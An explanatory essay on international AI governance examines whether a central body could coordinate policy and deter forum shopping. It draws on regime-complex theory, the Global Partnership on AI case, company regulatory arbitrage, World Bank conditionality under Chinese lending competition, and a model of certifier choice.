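# How a central AI governance body could coordinate policy and deter forum shopping

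## What policy coordination and forum shopping mean in AI governance

International AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions through which states, international organisations and companies try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used across borders. No single organisation is in charge. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg mapped more than a hundred institutions in 2025 and found no hierarchy among them and only a weak division of labour. Membership is also uneven. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important initiatives, and that about a hundred states were party to none.

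One response would be a central body, meaning a single international organisation with authority over AI or a large part of it. Its supporters hope it would make the rules in different policy areas fit together (policy coordination) and stop governments and companies from choosing whichever institution demands least of them (forum shopping). Scholars disagree about whether it would do either, partly because they use the terms loosely.

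### The vocabulary

A venue is any institution where someone can make, interpret or certify a rule. Venues include international organisations, tribunals, standards bodies and national regulators.

A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) takes this definition from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. In air traffic control, for example, a pilot flying from Lagos to Lisbon expects the controllers in every country on the route to use the same procedures, and the controllers expect the same of the pilot. Those expectations are as much a part of the regime as the treaties are.

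Three or more regimes form a regime complex when they deal with the same issue, share some members and affect one another. For example, a family that flees a war across a border is covered by refugee law, human rights treaties, labour migration rules and travel rules, each with its own organisations. Cihon and colleagues set the threshold at three, but Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, consider the exact number unimportant and focus entirely on the lack of hierarchy. Their focus is more useful for understanding forum shopping. Within a country, a higher court or the legislature can decide which of two conflicting rules prevails. Internationally, there is usually no authority whose decision everyone accepts, so an actor that loses in one venue can try to undo the result in another.

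Centralisation is the degree to which governance of an issue lies under one umbrella body, and its opposite is fragmentation. Trade is highly centralised because most of the worldwide rules fall under the World Trade Organization (WTO). International environmental law is fragmented across hundreds of agreements, some of them overlapping, with separate secretariats.

Policy coordination means making rules in different issue areas consistent, so that obeying one does not breach or defeat another. Rules on refrigerants lacked this consistency. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, manufacturers gave up refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer, and the protocol's members encouraged them to switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases. A refrigerator maker could therefore comply fully with the ozone treaty and still work against the climate treaties. States did not address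 this conflict until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which they gave themselves a long time to carry out. An AI developer would face a similar conflict if a privacy body told it to delete training data and a safety body told it to keep the same data for audits.

Forum shopping, which some writers call regime shopping, is choosing, leaving or creating a venue because its rules or likely outcomes suit the chooser. The familiar example is a plaintiff who looks for the court most likely to rule in their favour. Braithwaite and Drahos (2000) note in *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles* that one American judge called this a "national legal pastime".

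Forum shopping is easily confused with two related terms. Alter and Meunier (2009), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, treat forum shopping as the search for a favourable decision on a particular problem, and reserve "regime-shifting" for attempts to change the wider system of rules. Their example is the dispute over patents on medicines. Developing countries that richer members had outmanoeuvred at the WTO obtained statements about public health from bodies such as the World Health Organization, then used them to negotiate exceptions at the WTO. The other term, "strategic inconsistency", means that a state deliberately helps to write a contradictory rule in a second venue so that it can later choose which rule to follow. In that case the same act is both forum shopping and a failure of coordination. The HFC contradiction arose without forum shopping, because a remedy for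 one problem made another worse.

### Two kinds of shopper

States shop among international organisations. A government that dislikes the direction of talks in one body can press for talks in another where it has more votes, friendlier officials or a weaker mandate to face. Governments also do this for reasons that have little to do with the substance of the talks. Cihon and colleagues mention the wish to appease domestic pressure, and the convenience of moving a subject to a powerless forum, where governments can show constituents activity without having to change what they do.

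Companies shop among national jurisdictions when they move an activity to escape stricter rules. This is usually called regulatory arbitrage, and Chesterman thinks AI companies are likely to do it. The possibility also affects governments that never lose a company, because regulating early risks driving innovation to a more permissive country.

Companies can also shop among certifiers. When a rule requires an outside inspector to approve a product and the maker picks the inspector, the maker can look for a lenient one. States do the same with election monitors. Alter and Meunier report research by the political scientist Judith Kelley on governments that invited the monitors they thought most likely to approve the vote, then used differences between monitors' reports to defend suspect elections.

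The distinction between states and companies matters in designing a central body, because a treaty binds the states that join it and reaches companies only through them. The body might persuade every member to stop playing organisations off against each other and still do nothing about a developer that moves its work to a non-member. Conversely, a jurisdiction with a large market can set conditions for selling there that companies find hard to avoid, without a world organisation.

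### Four forms of forum shopping

Braithwaite and Drahos, who studied the global regulation of business, described three strategies of what they called forum-shifting. Cihon and colleagues draw on their work and add the creation of new venues, which gives four forms:

1. Moving an issue from one venue to another. Developed states did not want the UN Conference on Trade and Development to deal with intellectual property in trade. They pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and later to the WTO, over the protests of developing states.
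2. Abandoning a venue. The United States did this to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation. Part of the reasoning, Braithwaite and Drahos write, is that the shock of losing a powerful member and its money will make the organisation more compliant.
3. Creating a new venue. China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a counterweight to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the new bank pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year of operation.
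4. Setting several venues against each other. Once the WTO also had jurisdiction over intellectual property, WIPO had to compete with it for the favour of the United States, which could pursue the same agenda in both.

Some manoeuvres fall outside this list because the actor stays in the same forum. Braithwaite and Drahos describe "forum-blocking", in which a powerful state keeps a subject off an organisation's agenda. *Forum recasting* describes a struggle at the UN Commission on International Trade Law, where officials tried to change the institution by replacing private-sector participants with state officials. A central body would not protect against either tactic. It might well make both more attractive, since control over the agenda and who participates matters more in an organisation with no rivals.

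### Why the argument cuts both ways

Cihon, Maas and Kemp applied these ideas to AI when few international AI institutions existed. They published the argument twice in 2020, first as a conference paper and then in the journal *Global Policy*. *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the journal version, also applied it to the possible arrival of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers looked at how trade, environmental and security regimes had fared under more and less centralised arrangements, and left open what a central AI body would look like.

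The paper found that political power and cheaper participation favoured centralisation, while the slowness and brittleness of large institutions and the difficulty of getting many states to accept strict rules counted against it. It took no side on forum shopping and policy coordination, concluding only that a well-designed central body "may be able to" deter the first and achieve the second.

Centralisation can be expected to reduce forum shopping because an actor can shop only if it has an outside option, meaning something it can get by going to another venue or to none. Putting an issue under one body reduces those options. Weaker states would often gain the most from this, as the United States has backed most successful shifts of forum. Cihon and colleagues compare the influence of great powers to that of a monopsony, a market whose single buyer can largely dictate terms. They suspected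 something similar of large AI companies, which sent representatives to an expert group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, but did not appear to give the UN's Internet Governance Forum the same priority.

Yet the freedom to leave a forum sometimes helps get a rule made. In 2020, talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, were moving slowly, and frustrated campaigners threatened to go elsewhere. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines had already changed forums, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning them. If one body had held exclusive authority over weapons, neither campaign could have moved. Cihon and colleagues warned that leaving could invite more forum shopping and could produce an agreement that is weak or that nobody implements. Weaker states and non-state groups also use forum shopping to challenge the status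 quo, so a ban would take that option away from them as well as from the powerful.

A central body could coordinate policy by serving as a focal point, a place where everyone looks for the rule without first having to agree on where to look. A single organisation also has fewer conflicting mandates than ten separate ones, and its departments can talk to each other. Cihon and colleagues rest this case mainly on the WTO, under which common principles, such as equal treatment of all members, became the basis of world trade. The WTO also affected environmental treaties, whose negotiators grew so wary of conflicting with trade rules that they avoided trade measures in their own texts. This produced some coherence between the two fields, but only because environmental negotiators deferred to trade rules. A central AI body could have the same effect, and its designers would want to know beforehand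 whose rules would give way.

The case for coordination is stronger in AI because rules on computing power or data affect almost every use of the technology. A body that regulated either for military reasons, for example, would also be regulating their use in medicine and transport. Cihon and colleagues concluded that many AI issues are interdependent and that governments will need to deal with them together.

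However, separate institutions often coordinate without a superior. They exchange information through their secretariats and ask each other for help. Several organisations have tried to cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often because the members of the UN climate convention asked them to. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, a term from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as water and fisheries, go further. They argue that many decision-making centres can try different policies and learn from the results, and a central body could stifle this experimentation.

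Cihon and colleagues' main historical example of self-organisation is trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 and many regional and sectoral treaties gradually came together in the WTO, a central organisation, but only after decades in which forum shopping and inaction prevailed. Although the example shows that separate regimes can consolidate, it gives little support to the idea that they work well before then, and AI governance may not have decades to consolidate.

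Policy writers have nonetheless moved towards decentralisation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), many expected by 2024 that AI institutions would overlap, each covering specific uses and impacts. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) recommended expanding the distributed system instead of consolidating it, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) likewise favours networks over hierarchy or a single point of control. The most concrete version is in Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026), which describes how one instrument can serve as an "anchor" for others. For instance, companies' reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process could connect to the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act. Such links address coordination but do much less to deter forum shopping, because a company or state that finds the linked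 rules burdensome can still look for a venue outside the network.

Cihon and colleagues also questioned the whole debate, since the real obstacle may be geopolitical. The United States expressly supported the WTO, whose authority may simply have reflected American power. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, and a new organisation would not change their interests. Chesterman similarly objects that Maas, whose 2025 book develops the regime-complex argument at length, explains why "we" need global governance but not why the states and companies that hold power over AI would create it.

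The 2020 paper concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, it recommended monitoring whether existing institutions were organising themselves. It based these conclusions on other fields, with almost no record of AI forum shopping to examine.

### What would have to be true

The claim that a central body should be set up to deter forum shopping holds only if four conditions are all met.

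Forum shopping requires at least two venues that could plausibly rule on the same AI question, where neither has final authority. Having several institutions is not enough, since two bodies that only issue advice may offer a shopper no meaningful choice.

Forum shopping also requires actors to exploit the overlap. Alter and Meunier warn that forum shopping is the most discussed consequence of regime complexity but not necessarily the most common, and that real opportunities for it may be rarer than scholars imagine. A company may also open an office abroad for the engineers or the electricity rather than the rules.

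The exploitation has to do harm, meaning it leaves people worse off than a single venue would have. Moving to a new forum can also produce a stronger rule than the old forum's, as happened with the landmine ban.

Finally, the central body must be able to close the gap without unacceptable drawbacks. Alter and Raustiala point out that there are now so many international institutions that almost any new one, however broad its mandate, will overlap with existing ones. A central body that leaves the older venues open, or that important states can decline to join without consequence, gives forum shoppers one more venue to choose from.

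The argument from policy coordination does not depend on the second condition. Rules may conflict by accident, as they did over HFCs, and do damage even if nobody exploits them. A designer who found little forum shopping in AI could still have grounds for a central body, but would give it different powers, because authority to find and settle conflicts between rules would matter more than the means to keep members from leaving.

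## Finding out whether actors are forum shopping

Anyone proposing a central body can check two of these conditions before drafting a mandate: whether competing venues exist, and whether states or companies exploit them. The first step is to list the venues that deal with one AI issue and their members. The second is to compare what the venues' rules require. The third is to look for actors that suffered a setback in one venue and then gained a softer rule in another. The fourth is to rule out innocent reasons for the move, such as expertise, speed or cost. The later steps take more work, and a negative result in an early step can make them unnecessary.

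### Step 1: list the venues and their members

The list should cover one issue, such as testing powerful models before release, rather than AI as a whole. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes AI as a set of loosely connected problems. It finds little reason for the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons to coordinate with the engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses. A list that treated those two groups as rivals would exaggerate how much choice a forum shopper has. For each venue, the list should record the members and whether it issues binding rules, advice or certificates.

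The best-known count of members is in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity. The group counted how many of seven prominent non-UN initiatives each of the 193 UN member states had joined.

| Initiatives joined | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
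| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| None | 118 |

The sample consisted of the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Every state in the UN's Western group had joined at least one of them. In Africa, 48 of 54 states had joined none.

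No state outside the G7 could have reached the top row, because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement. The 54 states that had joined two or more are more relevant to forum shopping, because only they, little more than a quarter of the total, could play these initiatives off against each other as members. The other states could still create a new venue or turn to the UN, whose instruments the experts left out of the sample. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, so including it would have almost emptied the bottom row.

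A state's signature is also weak evidence of what a venue can do. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the states behind the UNESCO recommendation had worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools. The same caution applies to the UN's newer Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the Dialogue convened all 193 member states in July 2026.

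A company would draw up a different list, with standards bodies near the top. The Advisory Body counted three AI standards adopted by the main international standards bodies by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024. These standards bodies have no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency", so two standards can use the same word and require different things.

### Step 2: compare what the rules require

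A strict rule and a lax rule on the same subject usually do not contradict each other, because anyone who meets the strict one also meets the lax one. But the difference in strictness is enough to create an opportunity for forum shopping. The comparison should therefore record differences in strictness separately from contradictions, which are evidence of poor coordination.

Comparing statements of principle will miss most of the differences between jurisdictions that matter for forum shopping. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds that China, the United States, the European Union and a group of middle powers have broadly the same policy objectives but rank them differently. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness in AI, which all G20 members support. In the EU, applying that principle to facial recognition involves banning the technology,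 while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability. A more useful comparison would cover what a developer has to do, by when, who checks, and what happens if the developer refuses.

The number of texts makes the comparison difficult in practice. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) drew on 714 policy documents from just four organisations: the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. Governments can also appear to diverge when they are moving in the same direction at different speeds, as one speaker noted at a Brookings dialogue in April 2026. Repeating the comparison after a year or two would help to distinguish this from real divergence.

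### Tools for listing and comparing

Cihon and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2020 for monitoring AI institutions under three headings:

- Conflict: how far the principles, rules and other outputs of different bodies contradict or undermine each other over time.
- Coordination: whether the bodies take steps to complement each other, for example through liaison officers, joint projects and rules that reinforce one another.
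- Catalyst: whether the institutions organise themselves to fill gaps that none of them covers. In 2020 the gaps included cyberwarfare that uses AI.

Cihon and colleagues suggested three methods. Surveys would collect the views of experts and practitioners. Network analysis would map which institutions cite each other, revealing clusters that work in isolation and documents that many others depend on. Language-processing software would compare statements and minutes to detect whether one passage follows from another or contradicts it, a task known as entailment. They thought the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board, which coordinates the UN agencies, could review the results regularly. The OECD would be an awkward choice for this, because it is one of the venues states choose between.

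*Decoding AI Governance*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft in 2025, offers a newer set of tools. Its "stack" sorts instruments by how abstract they are, with multilateral declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and industry standards at the bottom. The stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025. The "map" plots those layers against subjects such as transparency or safety, so a reader can see, for instance, which subjects have many laws but few technical standards. "Anchors and hooks" link the instruments. An anchor supplies the foundation, and a hook connects it to another layer or subject. Different users may choose different anchors.

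The Brookings dialogue brought together people who might use these tools. They most often asked for a stack and map that someone keeps up to date, since the landscape can change within a week. They also wanted a view by sector, especially for health care and finance, and a way to show institutions changing roles, as when a safety institute moves from studying future risks towards enforcement. They lacked shared terms for basic distinctions, such as between a near miss and an actual failure. They also asked for clearer points of entry, so that a contribution to one venue could count in another, and for common benchmarks and assessment procedures that would let countries recognise each other's results. Some warned against "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments become foundations that the label is no longer useful.

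These tools and the 2020 scheme are useful for the first two steps, but they track institutions and documents rather than the governments and companies that forum shop. Two bodies could cite each other constantly and publish matching principles while a government used one of them to stall the other. Detecting that requires a record of who proposed what, where it failed and where it appeared next.

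### Step 3: look for moves that follow a setback

An actor may be forum shopping if it suffers a setback in one venue, such as a blocked proposal, an adverse ruling or a new legal duty, then moves to another venue and ends up under a softer rule. Comparing the duties recorded in step 2 shows whether the rule is softer.

A search for forum shopping can produce false positives. A large country that sits in dozens of venues will eventually lose in one and do well in another by chance. One safeguard is to check whether the actors that won in the original venue also moved. If they did, the loss probably does not explain the move.

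The search can also miss real cases. A government that expects to lose may never bring its proposal to the stricter venue, and a company may site its first project abroad without having had one at home. Some actors gain from another venue just by threatening to use it, so the search should include occasions when an actor cited a rival venue as its reason for refusing something.

### Step 4: rule out innocent explanations

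An actor may prefer a venue because the experts work there, because it decides faster or because it costs less. Each explanation can be checked. If the actor chose the venue for its experts, they should have been there before the move. If it chose the venue for speed, it should have shown some interest in finishing. A claim about cost should include an estimate of what the alternative would have cost.

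The most informative evidence is how a government responds once the innocent reason for its objection is gone. Suppose it objects that a new body would duplicate an old one, and the sponsors redesign the new body to avoid the overlap. If duplication was its only concern, the government should then drop its objection. If it keeps refusing until the body also loses powers, duplication was at most part of the reason. Motives are often mixed, so the result will often be a judgement about which reason mattered most.

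### The international AI panel

Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI in December 2018. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and intended the G7 to establish it. Canada's Prime Minister published a proposed mandate under which the panel would become a "global point of reference" for sharing research results and best practices, and would convene international AI initiatives. In 2019, G7 ministers recorded expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the EU. The United States was not on the list, and its veto ended the plan in the G7.

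The sponsors took the project to the OECD. In August 2019, around the time of the G7's Biarritz summit, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron set up a Global Partnership on AI with the OECD and several countries, according to Byrd's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020). Officials were still drafting the blueprint that November, with the OECD, Montreal and Paris as starting points, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019).

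The United States continued to hold out. Lynne Parker, its deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed". Parker also objected that it would duplicate the work of the OECD, whose AI principles the United States had endorsed and Parker did not consider too restrictive. The United States joined in May 2020, when the partnership launched. Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020) reports that Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer, credited changes to the group's scope and said that American negotiators had worked to make clear "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". Kratsios also presented the partnership as a counter to China.

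The case passes the first step because all G7 members also belonged to the OECD and neither body could overrule the other. The texts differ less than one might expect. At Biarritz the G7 leaders promised to share research results and best practices and to bring AI initiatives together, which is close to the wording of the panel's proposed mandate. The promise was loose enough for Byrd to rate every member as fully compliant. An advisory panel modelled on the climate panel would not have issued binding rules either, so the main softening was that the Americans ruled out any growth into a body that sets standards or makes policy.

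The third step gives an odd result. Canada and France suffered the setback and changed venue, but they got less than they had wanted. The United States gained the softer outcome without changing venue. It already had the OECD principles, an outside option that it liked, so it could wait while the sponsors scaled back their plan. An investigator who looked only for actors that changed venue after a setback would identify Canada and France and miss how the United States used the second venue.

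The United States seems to have cared more about what the partnership might do than about whether it duplicated the OECD's work. The overlap was real and would have been an innocent reason to refuse. But when Parker raised it, France and Canada were already planning for the partnership to have OECD support and to complement the OECD's other AI work, and the United States still refused. By Kratsios's account, the change in scope was what changed the American position. This evidence is fairly good by the standards of diplomacy, but it consists largely of what officials told journalists, and the wish to counter China may have mattered more than they admitted.

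Kratsios's later statements support the same conclusion. Axios (2025) reported that in September 2025 Kratsios, by then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. American officials had already objected to a restrictive body under the G7 and under the OECD. Since they have raised the same objection in all three venues, a central body would not remove it.

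The partnership's later merger looks different. Members of the partnership and the OECD discussed its future for several months, and Macron and Trudeau met privately about it at the G7 summit in June 2024, according to Science|Business. The OECD (2024) announced the merger that July, with a combined membership of 44 countries. The OECD (2024) proposal for the new arrangement promised more efficient processes, lower costs and equal footing for all members. No member had switched bodies after losing in one of them, and none escaped a stricter rule, since the partnership had made little progress towards agreeing any, as Roberts and colleagues observed that year. Cost is enough to explain the change. Under the 2020 monitoring scheme, the merger would count as coordination, and it left states with one fewer venue to choose from.

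### Regulatory arbitrage by AI companies

In the United Nations University article *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find one country's safety tests burdensome "might move" to a laxer one, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. Marwala argues from incentives and does not name or count any developers that have moved. Evidence about what companies do varies with the behaviour.

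Companies announce **delayed and withheld launches**, so the evidence that these happen is strong. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

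The motive is harder to establish. The main evidence is the companies' own statements, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay caused by engineering or translation problems. A public announcement can also be a bargaining tactic. It would help to check whether competitors launched similar products in the same market on time, and whether the delayed product had changed by the time it launched. Even where the rule did cause the delay, this is a weak form of arbitrage, because the company gives up customers, at least for a while, and has not moved any of its work to a jurisdiction with lighter rules.

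The evidence that companies locate or move their compute to avoid regulation is anecdotal. A country with light regulation may also attract them with cheap electricity, a grid connection, land and chips. Moving compute also wouldn't free a company from rules that apply wherever it sells its product, including much of the EU's AI Act.

The clearest example involves a trade restriction. Journalists reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were training models in data centres in South-East Asia, where they could use American chips that they could not lawfully obtain in China because of US export controls. Since the controls explain the choice of location, the case indicates that developers will move computation across borders when a rule makes that worthwhile. It does not establish that they would do the same to avoid a safety test, which is Marwala's concern.

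Companies have a motive to shop among standards bodies. Roberts and colleagues point out that governments may turn voluntary standards into legal requirements, and that the EU relies on standards bodies to spell out questions of value in its AI law. Companies help write those standards and have the least to gain from strict ones.

Evidence that actors are forum shopping is thin and open to other readings. Cihon and colleagues suspected that companies preferred the OECD's expert group to the UN's Internet Governance Forum. But a company might have chosen the OECD simply because its decisions would matter. The OECD was about to produce principles that dozens of governments would endorse, while the forum has no mandate to negotiate agreements or even to consolidate principles. Kratsios alleged in 2020 that Chinese technology companies were trying to shape facial-recognition standards at the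 UN. But he was an official of a rival government, and companies that build such systems would also have expertise to contribute.

Companies can also write standards outside the established bodies. Participants in the Brookings dialogue discussed new protocols for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The Model Context Protocol, for example, gives agents a common way to use tools and exchange data with them. Some participants found such private standards opaque and fast-moving. A plausible innocent reason for writing them is that developers needed their products to work together before a formal committee could have finished a standard.

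An investigator would test for forum shopping by comparing two bodies' drafts on the same subject, checking which is less strict, and then looking at who attended and what they proposed. Attendance alone can mislead, though. The Brookings participants noted that small organisations and civil society groups find the International Organization for Standardization's processes hard to enter, so their absence may have more to do with money than with strategy.

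## Judging whether forum shopping does harm

A government or company that moves to another venue for a softer rule does not necessarily make anyone worse off. The original venue's rule may have been pointless or unfair, or that venue may have been unable to agree on a rule at all. To judge harm, an investigator therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the government or company had stayed.

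### How an outside option weakens a rule

Suppose a government values a loan at 10, and each condition the lender attaches lowers that value by 1 because of the political trouble it causes. With no other lender available, the government will accept up to ten conditions. If a second lender then offers a loan worth 6 with no conditions, the government will turn down any package from the first lender with more than four conditions. The first lender may have to drop six conditions to keep the borrower, even though the government never takes the rival loan.

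A venue can therefore demand no more than the difference between what it offers and what the actor can get elsewhere. But an outside option changes nothing if the venue was already demanding no more than that, as would be the case if the first lender had asked for only three conditions.

A government negotiating with an AI developer over a new data centre can ask for safety inspections only up to the point where the developer would rather build in another country.

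Some venues go further and soften their rules to attract business. *Forum Selling* (Reilly and Klerman, 2016) describes this in courts. Some judges want to hear more cases for prestige, to benefit the local area or to help them win re-election. Plaintiffs choose the court, so these judges have a reason to make the law more favourable to plaintiffs. This harms defendants, who had no part in the choice, and the harm can outlast the case that attracted the judge's interest. An international secretariat that depends on a few members for money and attention has a similar incentive.

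The freedom to leave can also strengthen a rule. In a body that decides by consensus, every member has a veto, but that veto is weaker if the states that want a rule can finish the work elsewhere. A choice of forums can also help send each case to a suitable one. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that governments settle easier trade issues between themselves and take the hardest to the WTO, partly because WTO rules restrict coercion outside the organisation.

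### World Bank loans and competition from China

The World Bank makes many of its loans on the condition that the borrower carries out reforms, such as publishing government accounts or selling a state company. China lends to many of the same governments and rarely asks for reforms. If being able to go elsewhere weakens rules, we would expect the Bank to ask less of countries that can borrow from China.

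Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested this on 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 and reported 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. According to the working version, Hernandez (2015), the study compared the average number of conditions per project with the aid other donors had promised the year before. It controlled for each country's debt and income, the number of policy fields a loan covered, and how often the country voted with the United States at the UN. It also controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them at once.

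Aid from the main Western donors did not reduce the number of conditions, and after 2000, French and British aid was associated with more of them. This fits the idea of competition, because those governments help run the Bank and have little reason to undercut it.

The direction of the Chinese effect is more reliable than its size. The working version gives a 16% fall in the number of conditions when Chinese aid rises by one log point. That increase multiplies aid by about 2.7, so it is far larger than a percentage point. The same conversion implies that French aid raises the number of conditions by 219%, which is hard to believe. The results make more sense as numbers of conditions than as percentages. For example, covering one more policy field adds about 1.3 conditions. Read this way, multiplying Chinese aid by 2.7 removes about 0.15 of a condition from a loan, while African loans most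 often had between 10 and 20 conditions.

Hernandez's study has other weaknesses. He had to rely on an estimate of Chinese aid compiled from media reports, and he counted every condition equally, so a demand to publish a report weighs as much as a demand to privatise an industry. The effect lost statistical significance when he analysed China alone with fewer control variables. He also expected richer borrowers to gain most, since they have more bargaining power, but the effect of Chinese aid appeared only in low-income countries.

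Individual cases show the mechanism more clearly. When Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund planned to finance reconstruction on condition that the government became more transparent and stopped using oil as collateral for short-term loans. China offered a $2 billion loan backed by oil. Angola accepted it in 2003 and refused the World Bank and IMF programme. The Bank's database has no conditions for Angola, so the statistics don't include Angola's move to another lender.

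The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, scaled back its outside option. In 2008 it negotiated a minerals-for-infrastructure deal with Chinese companies worth $9.2 billion, at least 90% of its annual output. If it had signed, it would have lost large-scale debt relief from the Bank, the Fund and Western donors. The government valued that relief more than the full Chinese deal, so it cut the deal to $3 billion and withdrew the mining assets it had offered as collateral.

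Later findings on China's influence differ. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, examined the Bank's general budget loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and found that voting with the United States at the UN significantly predicted the number of conditions, while Chinese aid did not. The most distant voting records were associated with about 30% more conditions than the closest. Their interviews suggested that Bank staff favoured America's friends without Washington having to ask. They also learned that the team overseeing these loans had decided around 2012 to cut the usual number of conditions from 10 or 11 to 7 or 8. Someone who saw only the decline could have mistaken this internal decision for a response to a rival lender.

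McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* offers a way to reconcile the results. A threat to borrow from China helps a government only if the Bank believes it, and a government will save its leverage for the conditions it most dislikes. McLean found that borrowers that received more Chinese aid and took foreign policy positions closer to China's accepted fewer conditions, particularly on transparency and the rule of law. Such conditions can threaten an authoritarian government's hold on power.

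McLean's result comes closest to showing who loses from forum shopping. A government that bargains away a transparency condition benefits, but its citizens lose the chance to learn how it spends their money. The harm from escaping other conditions is less certain, because economists still disagree about whether the Bank's conditions help borrowers, and avoiding a useless condition does no damage. Likewise, an AI body that complained of losing a testing requirement to a rival venue would have to show that the tests worked.

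### When wary users discipline the choice of certifier

Forum shopping need not be harmful, even when a company picks its own inspector. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole showed this in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006), which analyses a game in three stages. First, the owner of a product or idea, called the sponsor, picks a certifier. The certifier then studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, sometimes asking for changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the sponsor's interests over quality for users. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users.

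A simplified example shows how this restrains the sponsor. Everyone can see one part of the product's quality, *a*. Only the certifier can discover the other part, *b*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between -1 and 1. Users gain *a* + *b* if they adopt the product and nothing if they do not. The certifier approves the product when *b* is at least *t*, a threshold that users know. A lower *t* means a softer certifier.

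1. After an approval, users know that *b* lies between *t* and 1. Its average value is (1 + *t*)/2.
2. They adopt only if they expect to gain or at least break even, which requires *a* + (1 + *t*)/2 ≥ 0.
3. Rearranging gives *t* ≥ -1 - 2*a*. This is the softest threshold that still persuades users.
4. The chance of approval is (1 - *t*)/2, so the sponsor wants *t* as low as step 3 allows.

The table compares this threshold with the one users would choose for themselves, which is to approve a product only when *a* + *b* is at least 0.

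| Known quality *a* | Softest usable threshold | Chance of approval | Threshold users would choose | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | -0.6 | 80% | 0.2 | 40% |
| -0.4 | -0.2 | 60% | 0.4 | 30% |

The sponsor of the weaker product has to pick a tougher certifier because users start out more suspicious of it. If *a* is 0 or more, users would adopt the product without a test, so the sponsor can use a certifier that approves everything. Lerner and Tirole's full model likewise predicts that sponsors of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers.

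Through this discipline, wary users can stop a sponsor from making them lose on average, but they cannot make the sponsor pick the certifier that is best for them. At the softest usable threshold, users break even on average, and half of the approved products leave them worse off than no product would. With *a* at -0.2, the certifier that users would have chosen approves half as many products, but adopters gain 0.4 on average.

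A sponsor can also win users over with concessions, such as a lower price or free use of a patent. Suppose a product with *a* at -0.4 earns its sponsor 1 if adopted, and each unit of concession reduces that profit by one unit. A concession of 0.2 makes the product as attractive as one with *a* at -0.2, so the sponsor can use the softer threshold of -0.6. The chance of approval rises from 60% to 80%, and expected profit rises from 0.6 to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

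Lerner and Tirole concluded that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partially regulating attractive ones lowers overall welfare. They also found that a sponsor with a limited choice of certifiers must concede more to users than it would like. Closing venues may therefore help users and hurt the sponsor without raising overall welfare.

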